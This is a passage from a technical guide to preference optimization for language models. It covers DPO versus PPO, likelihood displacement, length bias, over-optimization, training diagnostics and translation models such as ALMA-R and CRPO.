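Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh samples matter most when the reference model rarely writes the best responses. They tested this with two artificial rewards based on length. One favoured the shortest possible responses, which the reference model seldom produced. The other favoured responses close to the average length in the data.

The team trained with PPO and varied how many responses it sampled at a time, from 64 to 256, while keeping the size of each update the same. With larger samples, more updates used text from an earlier version of the model. Fresher samples gave better results when the reward favoured short responses, but made little difference when it favoured average length. The effect was largest when the preference data consisted mostly of responses unlike the reference model's own. Fresh samples also gave better results in experiments with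 human-like preferences and a 1.4-billion-parameter model, although these used other on-policy methods instead of PPO.

This fits how DPO works, since its loss depends only on the stored responses. As the policy moves away from them, they become less representative of the text it now writes. PPO calculates its KL penalty on the policy's current output, so it can adjust when a new kind of response appears.

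Xu, Fu and colleagues illustrate the gap with three responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third zero, and the data contain one pair, in which the first response beats the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second response has zero probability, so a policy that gives the first response 0.1 and the third 0.9 minimizes the loss. Under the RLHF objective, the third response must stay at zero. Real language models don't give any response exactly zero probability, but in a small simulation DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23.

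The same team also used the safety dataset to show how mismatched data affects DPO. Starting from a model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions, DPO produced safe answers 55.4% of the time. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on safe responses from the dataset, the figure rose to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%. Four rounds of iterative DPO reached 99.9%. PPO reached 99.5% without the extra fine-tuning.

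The studies also measure different things. The sentiment experiment measured how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence, while later studies mostly compared final quality, regardless of how far the policy had moved. A method that gains less reward at a given divergence can still end up with better answers. A badly configured PPO is a less likely explanation for the sentiment result, because Rafailov and colleagues used batches of 1,024, normalized the rewards and tuned the settings.

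In Xu, Fu and colleagues' dialogue experiment, iterative DPO closed about 63% of the gap in reward score between DPO and PPO, so much of PPO's lead did not depend on the PPO algorithm. But iterative DPO also used a reward model to label its new pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from fresh samples and how much from the reward model. Tajwar and colleagues report that on-policy sampling and lowering the probability of bad responses have complementary benefits, which also supports combining DPO's loss with fresh samples.

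### When the policy cannot express the reward

Even with unlimited, accurate preference data, DPO and RLHF can lead to different policies, because a real network can represent only some probability distributions. Gopalan and colleagues prove in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO finds the closest reward to the true reward that the policy can express, weighting each kind of pair by how often it appears in the data, so the mix of pairs affects the result.

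In their example, three responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so making A more probable makes B less probable. θ starts at zero, where all three are equally likely. The table shows the example for β = 10, first with nearly all pairs comparing A with C, then with nearly all comparing A with B.

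| | True reward | Start | DPO, mostly A–C pairs | DPO, mostly A–B pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 2 | 33.3% | 36.7% | 31.7% |
| Probability of B | 3 | 33.3% | 30.1% | 35.0% |
| Probability of C | 1 | 33.3% | 33.2% | 33.3% |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.97 | 2.02 |

Judges prefer A to C 73% of the time. The policy can match this rate only by raising θ, which lowers the probability of B, the best response. The policy then favours A over B, and its average reward falls below the starting value. RLHF with a correct reward model would reach approximately the values in the last column with any mix of pairs, because it updates the policy according to the effect on average reward.

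The preferences here fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so this problem has a different cause from the one that arises when no score can fit the preferences. It is unclear how much the problem matters in practice. A one-parameter policy is an extreme case, and the theory applies to large values of β, where the policy barely changes. RLHF's advantage also depends on learning the right reward.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) had already constructed a case in which DPO leaves the policy unchanged. Gopalan and colleagues object that this case relies on an unusually symmetric reward. In general, a separate reward model should help when it can represent the true reward and the policy cannot. If it is too small or generalizes badly, PPO will pass the reward model's errors on to the policy, and training directly on the pairs may be safer.

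Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of every response in the data, so the loss for a pair becomes

−log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) + δ_w − δ_l)

A penalty is meant to restrict the δ values to the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. In the example, the δ values can be 2.5, 2.5 and 1. Subtracting them from the true rewards leaves −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which the policy can express. The policy then moves towards B even if most of the pairs compare A with C.

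The researchers trained three models with up to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and tested them on other data. DPO raised the largest model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, from 25.4% to 27.1%. Accuracy reached 31.7% with IPO, 32.6% with DPO-Positive and 39.3% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO also did best in nearly all the other tests.

These experiments did not include PPO, so they do not show that AuxDPO reaches the RLHF solution in a real language model. The reason the method works is also uncertain. A language model usually has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so strictly enforcing the restriction would probably force every δ to zero and turn AuxDPO back into DPO. The gains must therefore depend on how loosely the penalty enforces the restriction, and some may come from the δ values absorbing noisy labels.

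### Published training recipes

In 2024, Xu, Fu and colleagues wrote that products such as ChatGPT and Claude used PPO, while DPO often led on academic benchmarks. Meta's Llama 3 team took an approach between the two that year. Over six rounds, they collected new human comparisons of their latest models' answers, then repeated supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

Many later recipes use reinforcement learning mainly where software can check the answer. Tülu 3, from late 2024, starts with supervised fine-tuning, continues with DPO and ends with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics problems with known answers. Its preference data include responses from the fine-tuned model, so the DPO stage is partly on-policy. Olmo 3, from 2025, uses the same order, but the preference pairs for its reasoning model came from two other models.

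After some initial fine-tuning, DeepSeek trained R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) rather than DPO. GRPO is a variant of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt, so it needs no value model. The rewards for mathematics and code came from checking the answers, but DeepSeek still used reward models trained on preferences for general requests.

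## Running the training and recognizing failure

DPO is simpler to set up than PPO, but a failing run can be hard to notice because the loss can keep falling while the model gets worse.

### Setting up a run

1. Start from an SFT model and keep a frozen copy as the reference model. If the pairs come from other models, SFT on the preferred responses first brings the policy closer to the data.
2. Run the frozen copy over the dataset once and store its log-probability for each response. For 60,000 pairs, these numbers fill about half a megabyte. They are valid only for the exact tokens that the model processed, so any change to the prompt format or the maximum length means computing them again.
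3. Exclude the prompt tokens, so that each log-probability covers only the response. The marker that ends the response belongs in the sum, because the model learns from it when to stop. In plain DPO, including the prompt by mistake has no effect on the loss, since both responses follow the same prompt and its log-probability cancels out. It does distort an SFT term, losses that average over tokens, and the logged values.
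4. Check the loss before the first update. It should be 0.693 for every pair. Any other value means that the policy and the stored numbers don't match, for example because the prompt format has changed.
5. Train for one or a few epochs, saving checkpoints and generating sample outputs along the way.

The best β depends on the model and the data. In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo, Li and Chen (2025) tried 0.1, 0.03, 0.01, 0.003 and 0.001 for every method they compared. That grid is a reasonable starting point.

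Preference optimization typically uses much lower learning rates than SFT. The original DPO experiments used batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate that rose to 0.000001 over the first 150 steps. At that batch size, one epoch over 60,000 pairs takes about 940 updates.

Developers can train all the weights or only a small adapter such as LoRA. Training an adapter takes far less memory and usually requires a higher learning rate.

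Studies of how direct training fails vary in their settings. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained all the weights of a model from the openly released Pythia family. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, compared three sizes of Pythia. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained a LoRA adapter on a newer model.

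| | Park and colleagues | Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues | Pipano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | Pythia, 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Data | Summaries of Reddit posts; dialogues with an assistant | Summaries of Reddit posts | Summaries of Reddit posts |
| Comparison | DPO with β at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, with and without a length penalty | DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β | DPO and a new loss, SquaredPO |
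| Epochs | Up to 2 | 1 | 4 |

The number of epochs matters less than these figures suggest, because the best checkpoint often comes early. A developer who saves only the final model can miss it. In one of Park and colleagues' dialogue runs, DPO reached its highest win rate within the first 10% of the first epoch. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that many runs with a weak KL constraint peaked after 25% of the data.

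### What to log

Training software reports the loss and usually the share of pairs that the implicit rewards rank correctly. Neither is a good guide to output quality. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues compared both with win rates judged by GPT-4 and found little or no relationship for DPO and SLiC. They found a weak relationship for IPO, but only because larger models both fitted the data better and wrote better summaries. The relationship disappeared among models of the same size.

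A useful log also contains these values:

- The log-probabilities of preferred and dispreferred responses, separately, with their changes from the reference model.
- The margin, on training pairs and on pairs kept out of training.
- The KL divergence from the reference model, estimated on fresh samples from the policy. A value computed on the stored pairs does not measure the same thing.
- The length of generated outputs, next to that of the SFT model's outputs and the preferred responses.
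- Quality on prompts kept out of training, as a win rate or a task metric.

It also helps to track the lowest log-ratio of any single token in a response. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) examined how DPO changed the probabilities of individual tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most log-ratios lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in a response was typically around −10, which means that token became about 22,000 times less probable than before training. A few such tokens can account for much of the fall in a response's probability. This may explain why a model's outputs often improve even as the preferred responses in its training data become less probable.

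### Likelihood displacement

For the pair from the TED talk, log-probabilities of −50 and −57 give the same DPO loss, 0.341, as the −38 and −45 in the successful case. But at −50 the preferred translation is about 3,000 times less probable than at the start of training, while at −38 it is 55 times more probable.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a decrease in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the loss also decreases. They call it benign if the probability goes to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

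Some decrease in the probability of the preferred responses is normal. Developers often fine-tune the starting model on these responses, so they resemble samples from the reference model. For such samples, the average of log(π/π_ref) is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero at the start and negative after any change to the policy. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues plotted win rates against the size of this decrease and found that they first rose as the preferred responses became less probable, then fell.

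Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can be catastrophic even in a very simple case. They prompted a model to say, in one token, whether it agreed with a statement. After SFT, they ran DPO on a single prompt with one preferred and one dispreferred token, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table gives the average probability of the preferred token before training and at its lowest point.

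| Model | Preferred | Dispreferred | Probability of the preferred token | Unwanted tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma, 2 billion | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the preferred token was "Yes" and the dispreferred one "No", the probability of "Yes" also fell, from 0.99 to 0.03 with Llama 3. The probability moved to variants such as lowercase "yes", so the displacement was benign. Earlier explanations for displacement were limited model capacity, long responses or interference between many training examples. None of these can fully explain it, since the experiment used one prompt and one-token answers.

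The cause lies partly in how a model represents words. Its last layer assigns a vector to every token. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying its vector with a hidden vector that represents the text so far, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred one's. Every token whose vector points in a similar direction also gets a higher score, regardless of its meaning.

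This invented example has three tokens with two-dimensional vectors. The vectors for "No" and "Never" differ by (1, 1), so a step of (1, 1) changes each token's score by the sum of the two coordinates of its vector.

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−2, 1) | −1 | 85% | 24% |
| Never | (−3, 0) | −3 | 10% | 0.4% |
| Yes | (2, 1) | +3 | 5% | 76% |

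The log-probability of "No" has risen by 2 relative to that of "Never", so the DPO loss has decreased. But "Never" is more strongly negative than "No", and moving the model away from it also moves the model towards "Yes".

### Similar pairs

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score for the risk that a pair poses. Let h_w be the sum of the model's hidden vectors over all positions in the preferred response, and h_l the same sum for the dispreferred one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

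CHES = h_w · h_l − ‖h_w‖²

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. Computing it takes one pass over the data. The team trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the more the probability of the preferred responses fell, and on the lowest-scoring pairs it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict this effect, so comparing the wording alone is a poor substitute for the score.

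The consequences were serious in a test of safety training. The researchers had each model write two responses to every prompt in a set of unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench. They marked refusals as preferred to compliance and used a reward model to break ties. After DPO on these pairs, which should have increased refusals, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The rates on unseen prompts fell similarly.

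For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the model was learning to prefer one refusal to another. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding an SFT term while training on the full data also prevented the drop in refusal rates, but they rose less than with filtering.

Results were similar when the team kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when it kept more. A simpler precaution than such drastic filtering is to avoid building pairs that cause the problem. Most of the low-scoring pairs contained one refusal and one harmful answer, and DPO on human-labelled responses from a varied set of models did not cause the problem.

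Near-duplicates also occur in general datasets. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found an UltraFeedback pair in which both answers explain, in almost the same words, that Dan took a coke from the cooler. Exact duplicates are harmless under DPO because their gradients cancel, but near-duplicates are risky. These include the nearly correct translations that Xu and colleagues wanted as dispreferred examples, though CPO's SFT term provides some protection there.

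Other pairs may also contribute. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes interference, in which updates for one pair change the probabilities of related responses in other pairs. The damage is probably greatest where few responses are correct, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out for mathematics.

### Repairing the loss

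Guo and colleagues trace the problem to the loss rather than to faults in the data, which filtering is meant to fix. They call the loss underdetermined because adding the same amount to both log-probabilities leaves it unchanged.

They show that DPO's loss, averaged over all possible pairs, has the same gradient as the sum of two parts. One part raises or lowers the log-probability of each response according to its score, s(y), which is its average chance of winning minus one half. The other part is a regularizer that keeps the policy close to the reference model:

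½ · E[KL(B(½) ‖ B(σ(r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂))))]

Here B(p) is the distribution of a coin flip that lands heads with probability p, and r̂ is the implicit reward. The regularizer is smallest when all implicit rewards are equal. It doesn't use preference labels, so in principle it could cover every possible response. In practice, DPO computes it only for the labelled pairs, so it depends only on the gap between the two rewards in each pair, and both rewards can rise or fall together without changing it.

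Covering every response is impossible, but Guo and colleagues' method, Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO), groups all the unlabelled ones into a single "hyper response". Its probability is 1 minus the probabilities of the labelled responses, so it costs almost nothing to compute. For pairs, the method amounts to DPO with extra comparisons, in which each labelled response ties with the hyper response. For long texts, the hyper response has a probability of almost exactly 1 both before and after training. Leaving out constants, the loss for one pair is therefore close to

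L_DPO + k · [T(βu_w) + T(βu_l)], with T(a) = −log σ(a) − log σ(−a)

where u_w and u_l are again the log-ratios of the two responses and k is a positive weight. T is lowest when a response is exactly as probable as it was under the reference model. Guo and colleagues prove that at the optimum, if one exists, preferred responses gain probability relative to unlabelled ones and dispreferred responses lose it.

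Other researchers have found simpler repairs. In DPO-Shift, Yang and colleagues multiply the dispreferred response's implicit reward by a factor slightly below 1. This raises the probability of preferred responses but tends to reduce the margin, and both effects grow as the factor gets smaller. Im and colleagues' N-DPO averages log-probabilities over tokens and adds a penalty when the combined per-token probability of the two responses changes:

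λ · [log((p_w + p_l) / (p_w,ref + p_l,ref))]²

where p is a response's geometric mean probability per token. The penalty pushes hardest on the least probable tokens, the outliers that cause much of the displacement.

The table shows these losses applied to the translation example, with β at 0.1 and lengths of 20 and 25 tokens as before. Only the comparison within each row is meaningful.

| Loss | Log-probabilities −38 and −45 | Log-probabilities −50 and −57 |
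|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.341 | 3.14 |
| DPO-Shift, factor 0.95 | 0.348 | 0.366 |
| PRO for pairs, k = 1 | 3.22 | 3.92 |
| Penalty added by N-DPO, λ = 1 | 0.001 | 0.319 |

All the repairs give the displaced case a higher loss, though with a factor of 0.95 the difference under DPO-Shift is small.

Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective, which penalizes moving away from the reference model only on responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has a higher reward, the best policy for that objective gives each response in the dataset at most 37% (1/e) of its original probability. SquaredPO removes this effect by dividing β by π/π_ref separately for each response. With β = 0.1, when a dispreferred response has lost 3 units of log-probability and the preferred one has not changed, DPO's margin is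 0.3 and SquaredPO's is 6.0. SquaredPO's loss on the pair is therefore close to zero long before the probabilities have collapsed. Pipano and colleagues describe the resulting quality as competitive with DPO's.

PRO has the most detailed published results. Guo and colleagues aligned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and reported each method's best result over five values of β.

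| | SFT only | DPO | KTO | PRO for pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate corrected for length | 8.7% | 18.4% | 17.4% | 20.2% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 4.87 | 5.52 | 5.98 | 6.06 |
| IFEval, following exact instructions | 2.4% | 19.2% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| ARC, science questions | 51.5% | 61.8% | 55.4% | 61.3% |

PRO's clearest advantage over DPO is in following exact instructions. It led by a modest 1.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, and DPO was slightly ahead on ARC. Im and colleagues report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These papers use different models and data, so we can't tell from them which fix is best.

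For most projects, removing near-duplicate pairs is a sensible first step because it doesn't change the loss. An SFT term is easy to add, but it can limit the model's performance, as it did in Gorbatovski and colleagues' ORPO test. A new loss is worth trying if the probability of the preferred responses keeps falling and the sampled outputs get worse.

### Growing length

Models trained with DPO often write longer and longer responses, even when the preferred responses in the data are only slightly longer than the dispreferred ones. In the dialogue dataset that Park and colleagues used, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and dispreferred ones 75.7. For the Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The DPO models wrote responses about twice as long on average, well outside the usual range of the training data. Smaller values of β led to longer outputs.

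Park and colleagues looked for the cause of the length bias in the implicit reward. The reward had little or no correlation with length on the responses in the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on the policy's own outputs. The bias therefore appears mainly in text unlike the training data, and a developer who checks only the pairs in the dataset will probably miss it.

Their remedy subtracts a penalty of α per token from the reward in the RLHF objective. Repeating the DPO derivation with the new reward gives

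L = −log σ(β(u_w − u_l) + α(|y_w| − |y_l|))

At the start of training, u_w and u_l are zero. If α is 0.01, the gradient weight is 0.38 instead of 0.5 when the preferred response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.62 when it is 50 tokens shorter. So the model learns less from pairs where the longer response won and more from pairs where the shorter one won.

The penalty greatly reduced length. To measure win rates, GPT-4 compared 256 outputs from each model with the preferred responses in the data. Models trained with a small β and the penalty produced outputs about as long as those from models trained with β = 0.5 and no penalty, but their win rates were nearly 20% higher for dialogue and 15% higher for summaries. Part of that gain comes from the smaller β. At the same β, the penalty changed win rates only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant. This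 is still a good result, because the outputs were much shorter and GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers.

Without the penalty, outputs in the dialogue experiment nearly doubled in length within the first 10% of an epoch, and the win rate never improved after that. With it, the win rate rose steadily over two epochs. The final model did better than the one without the penalty, while its outputs were almost half the length and its KL divergence was less than 40% as large.

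*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the extra tokens of a longer response count in the loss, and reports outputs 10% to 40% shorter with better performance. A sudden increase in length is an even clearer warning in tasks that set the right length, such as translation, because it suggests added material or repetition.

KTO can also produce longer outputs, although it has separate goals for good and bad responses. When Guo and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on the dialogue data with β = 0.1, average length under KTO rose from 113.6 to 235.6, and the win rate fell by 6.6 points. Length also rose sharply under DPO and the win rate fell by a large amount, while both stayed almost constant under PRO.

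### Over-optimization

Length is only one way for a model to score well without improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the general problem in RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label the training data for a second reward model. They then optimized a policy for the second model's score and measured how the gold score changed. Too much of this optimization can lower the gold score.

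DPO has no separate reward model, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same pattern. They trained on the Reddit summaries and measured true quality by win rates judged by GPT-4. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The smallest model got worse almost immediately. The largest degraded less, especially with IPO, which showed little or no over-optimization at that size.

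A formula from the earlier work on reward models describes the curve:

R(d) = d(a − b log d), with d = √KL

Here R is the quality, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Setting the derivative to zero shows that quality peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a is three times b, for example, the peak is at d = 7.4, or a KL divergence of about 55. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the results are stronger evidence for a single peak than for this exact shape. The peak's position depends on the model, so a developer has to find it by testing checkpoints.

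The length penalty did not prevent over-optimization in these experiments and may have made it worse. At low KL, the model with the penalty had lower win rates than the one without, although it did better once the comparison was corrected for length.

This happens because many policies can have the same loss, including some that favour responses nobody has judged. Xu, Fu and colleagues give an example with three responses. When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained small networks on a single preference between two sequences of actions, DPO, IPO and SLiC all ended up giving substantial probability to sequences not in the data.

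The usual remedies are an earlier checkpoint, a larger β or fresh pairs sampled from the current policy. A larger β is not always enough. When Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the "good" labels in the dialogue data, models trained with KTO and PRO repeated meaningless tokens and had win rates of 22.6% and 5.6%. Raising β tenfold and then a hundredfold did not solve the problem. PRO's regularizer has its own weight, separate from β, and increasing that weight raised PRO's win rate to 57.2%, slightly above the result with all the labels.

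### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO loss is not 0.693 before the first update | Stored reference values don't match the policy | Recompute them for a few pairs | Use the same tokens, prompt format and maximum length, then store the values again |
| Loss stays near 0.693 | Learning rate too low, or pairs that are duplicated or contradictory | See whether the log-probabilities move at all; read some pairs | Raise the learning rate, or clean the data |
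| Preferred responses lose some probability, but outputs improve | Normal movement away from the reference model | Quality on unseen prompts | None; keep monitoring |
| Preferred responses lose probability and outputs become wrong or unsafe | Catastrophic displacement, often from similar pairs | CHES scores; lowest log-ratios of single tokens | Remove similar pairs; then try an SFT term, DPO-Positive or PRO |
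| Outputs get much longer | Small length bias in the data, amplified by a low β | Compare lengths with the SFT model's outputs and the preferred responses | Length penalty, larger β or an earlier checkpoint |
| Margin keeps growing while quality falls | Over-optimization | Plot quality against KL for several checkpoints | Earlier checkpoint, larger β, IPO or fresh pairs |
| Outputs repeat themselves or make no sense | Policy too far from the reference model, or very few good examples | Read samples; measure KL | Lower learning rate, larger β or a stronger regularizer; more good examples |

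## Translation

Most sentences have many acceptable translations, so no single example defines the right answer. A translation can also read well despite a small but serious error, such as omitting a negation, a name or half a clause. A preference pair can show the model such an error directly by pairing the flawed translation with a better one.

Human references can be flawed too. Xu and colleagues cite a Chinese sentence from FLORES-200 about a man named Martelly and Haiti's provisional electoral council, the CEP. The human reference reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", which makes little sense to anyone who doesn't know the abbreviation. GPT-4 and the ALMA translation model both gave the council's full name.

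### Where the pairs come from

Human judgments are the most direct source of preference data, but people often see little difference between strong systems. Xu and colleagues had people compare GPT-4 with Google Translate on 1,056 Wikipedia sentences translated from English into German and the same number translated into Chinese. The judges called 19% of the German pairs and 27% of the Chinese pairs ties, which left 1,627 usable pairs from more than 2,000 judgments.

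Post-edits are machine translations that human translators have corrected. Many companies already collect them, and *Post-edits are preferences too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) treats each corrected version as preferred to the original output, which gives a pair without further labelling. The two versions usually share most of their words, so the pair isolates the translator's changes. This similarity can also raise the risk of likelihood displacement, which is higher for pairs that the model represents in nearly the same way.

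The cheapest preference labels come from a quality-estimation metric, a trained model that scores a translation by comparing it with the source text alone. It can rank any number of candidates, but the policy also learns the metric's errors. For the MT-Pref dataset, Agrawal, De Souza and colleagues (2024) used automatic metrics to model users' preferences.

### ALMA-R

CPO was developed for ALMA-R, a translation model from 2024. Its starting point was ALMA-13B-LoRA, a version of Llama 2 that had already had further training on text in several languages and then on human translations. Xu and colleagues built the preference data from FLORES-200 in three steps:

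1. Collect three translations of each sentence: the human reference, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA itself.
2. Score all three with the metrics KIWI-XXL and XCOMET and average the two scores.
3. Make the highest-scoring translation the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one the dispreferred response, and discard the third.

The data covered translation between English and German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian, with about 2,000 sentences for each of the ten directions. Including the human-labelled set, the total was about 22,000 sentences. Training updated only a LoRA adapter with 12 million weights, 0.1% of the model's size. One epoch in batches of 128 takes about 170 updates.

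The table shows average scores on test sets from WMT, an annual machine translation conference that also runs a competition.

| | From English, KIWI-XXL | From English, XCOMET | Into English, KIWI-XXL | Into English, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 83.47 | 92.85 | 80.10 | 85.77 |
| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 93.23 | 82.60 | 89.41 |
| WMT competition winners | 84.81 | 93.78 | 81.19 | 87.13 |
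| ALMA before preference training | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| SFT on the preferred translations | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 84.74 | 93.53 | 82.42 | 89.05 |
| CPO (ALMA-R) | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |

ALMA-R scored higher than GPT-4 and the competition winners when translating from English, and about the same as GPT-4 when translating into English. On the following year's test data, its average KIWI-XXL score was 78.97, compared with 77.72 for the winners.

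To interpret these differences, Xu and colleagues use estimates by Kocmi and colleagues (2024) of how often people agree with a metric's ranking of two systems, given the difference in score. For both metrics in the table, a difference of 1.24 points corresponds to 80% agreement. CPO's gain of 3.08 on KIWI-XXL for translation from English corresponds to more than 90%. DPO's loss of 0.59 corresponds to only about 65%, so plain DPO probably made little difference. Xu and colleagues used the same metrics to choose the preference pairs and to grade the models, although bilingual raters also gave ALMA-R higher marks in a smaller test of translation from Chinese into English.

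### What made the difference

The SFT term explains most of CPO's advantage over DPO. Adding it to DPO closed 73% of the gap in KIWI-XXL for translation from English and almost all of it for translation into English. The main benefit of dropping the reference model was therefore lower memory and compute use.

For translation from English, SFT on the preferred translations and plain DPO each lowered the score slightly, but combining them raised it by about two points. This pattern would fit likelihood displacement, with the SFT term keeping good translations probable while the preference term makes bad ones less probable, but Xu and colleagues do not report the log-probabilities that would confirm this. In contrast, the chat model tested by Gorbatovski and colleagues did worse with an SFT term.

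The quality of the dispreferred translations also mattered. In one test, the researchers replaced them with damaged copies of the preferred ones, deleting words at random and swapping neighbouring words. For translation from English, the KIWI-XXL score was 83.13 instead of 85.74. The CPO formula suggests why. A strong model already gives garbled text a very low probability, so the preference term gives these pairs little weight. If the damaged copy's log-probability is 40 lower and β is 0.1, the pair's weight is 0.018, compared with 0.5 for two equally probable translations.

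Removing ALMA's own candidate translations from the triplets noticeably lowered scores for translation from English, and removing GPT-4's lowered scores for translation into English. Using only one of the two metrics to choose the pairs made little difference.

The human-labelled pairs had almost no effect. For translation from English, the average KIWI-XXL score was 85.74 with them and 85.75 without them. Xu and colleagues suspect that the many ties and the judges' biases were responsible, and they disagreed with some of the judges' choices. The test also used few human-labelled pairs, which covered only two of the ten directions, and it relied on automatic metrics, which would miss an improvement that only people would notice.

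### Choosing pairs from many candidates

ALMA-R's pairs came from only three candidate translations per sentence. A developer who samples many more from the model itself must choose which two to compare. In *CRPO*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 translations of each sentence from the 7-billion-parameter ALMA model and scored them with smaller versions of the same two metrics.

The highest-scoring translation becomes the preferred response. Pairing it with the lowest-scoring one seems natural, but the model may already consider that translation very improbable. CRPO (Confidence-Reward driven Preference Optimization) instead looks for a worse translation that the model is more likely to produce than the best one. It chooses the candidate with the highest value of

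CR+ = K · [R(y_w) − R(y_l)] + log π_ref(y_l) − log π_ref(y_w)

where R is the metric score between 0 and 1, and K, set to 50, brings the two parts to a similar scale. In this invented example, A is the best translation:

| Candidate | Metric score | Log-probability | CR+ when paired with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | −42 | – |
| B | 0.85 | −38 | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| C | 0.60 | −60 | 17.5 − 18 = −0.5 |

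Choosing by the metric alone would pair A with C, although the model already gives A about 66 million times the probability of C. CRPO pairs A with B, which is a worse translation than A but 55 times as probable. A second version, CR×, multiplies the two differences instead of adding them, so it doesn't need K.

Cui and colleagues then trained with DPO and an SFT term. The table gives averages over ten translation directions, multiplied by 100.

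| Training pairs | KIWI-XL | XCOMET-XL |
|---|---|---|
| None (ALMA-7B) | 73.06 | 92.03 |
| ALMA-R's triplets | 73.71 | 92.74 |
| Best and worst of 64 by metric score | 73.87 | 92.51 |
| Chosen by model probability alone | 73.71 | 92.65 |
| CR× | 74.51 | 93.07 |
| CR+ | 74.62 | 93.11 |

The comparison with ALMA-R's triplets doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because CRPO also uses the model's own samples. Comparing CR+ with the best-and-worst row is a cleaner test because both use the same 64 candidates. CR+ scored 0.75 points higher on KIWI-XL and 0.60 higher on XCOMET-XL. The gains are modest, but they come from better selection and need no extra labels.

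The method also raised the KIWI-XL score of NLLB, a translation model with an older encoder–decoder design, from 70.01 to 72.07. On NLLB, it beat the strongest alternative, which samples candidates according to their metric scores, by only 0.24 points.

### Omissions that metrics overlook

Even careful selection fails if the metric misses an error. In *M2PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested KIWI-XXL and XCOMET on HalOmi, a benchmark of translations with invented or missing content. They compared both metrics with a coverage score from 0 to 100, which is Gemini 2.0 Flash's estimate of how much of the source's meaning a translation preserves. Both metrics identified very bad and nearly perfect translations. Between coverage scores of 30 and 80, however, metric scores did not reliably rise with coverage, and fluent translations with missing content often scored well.

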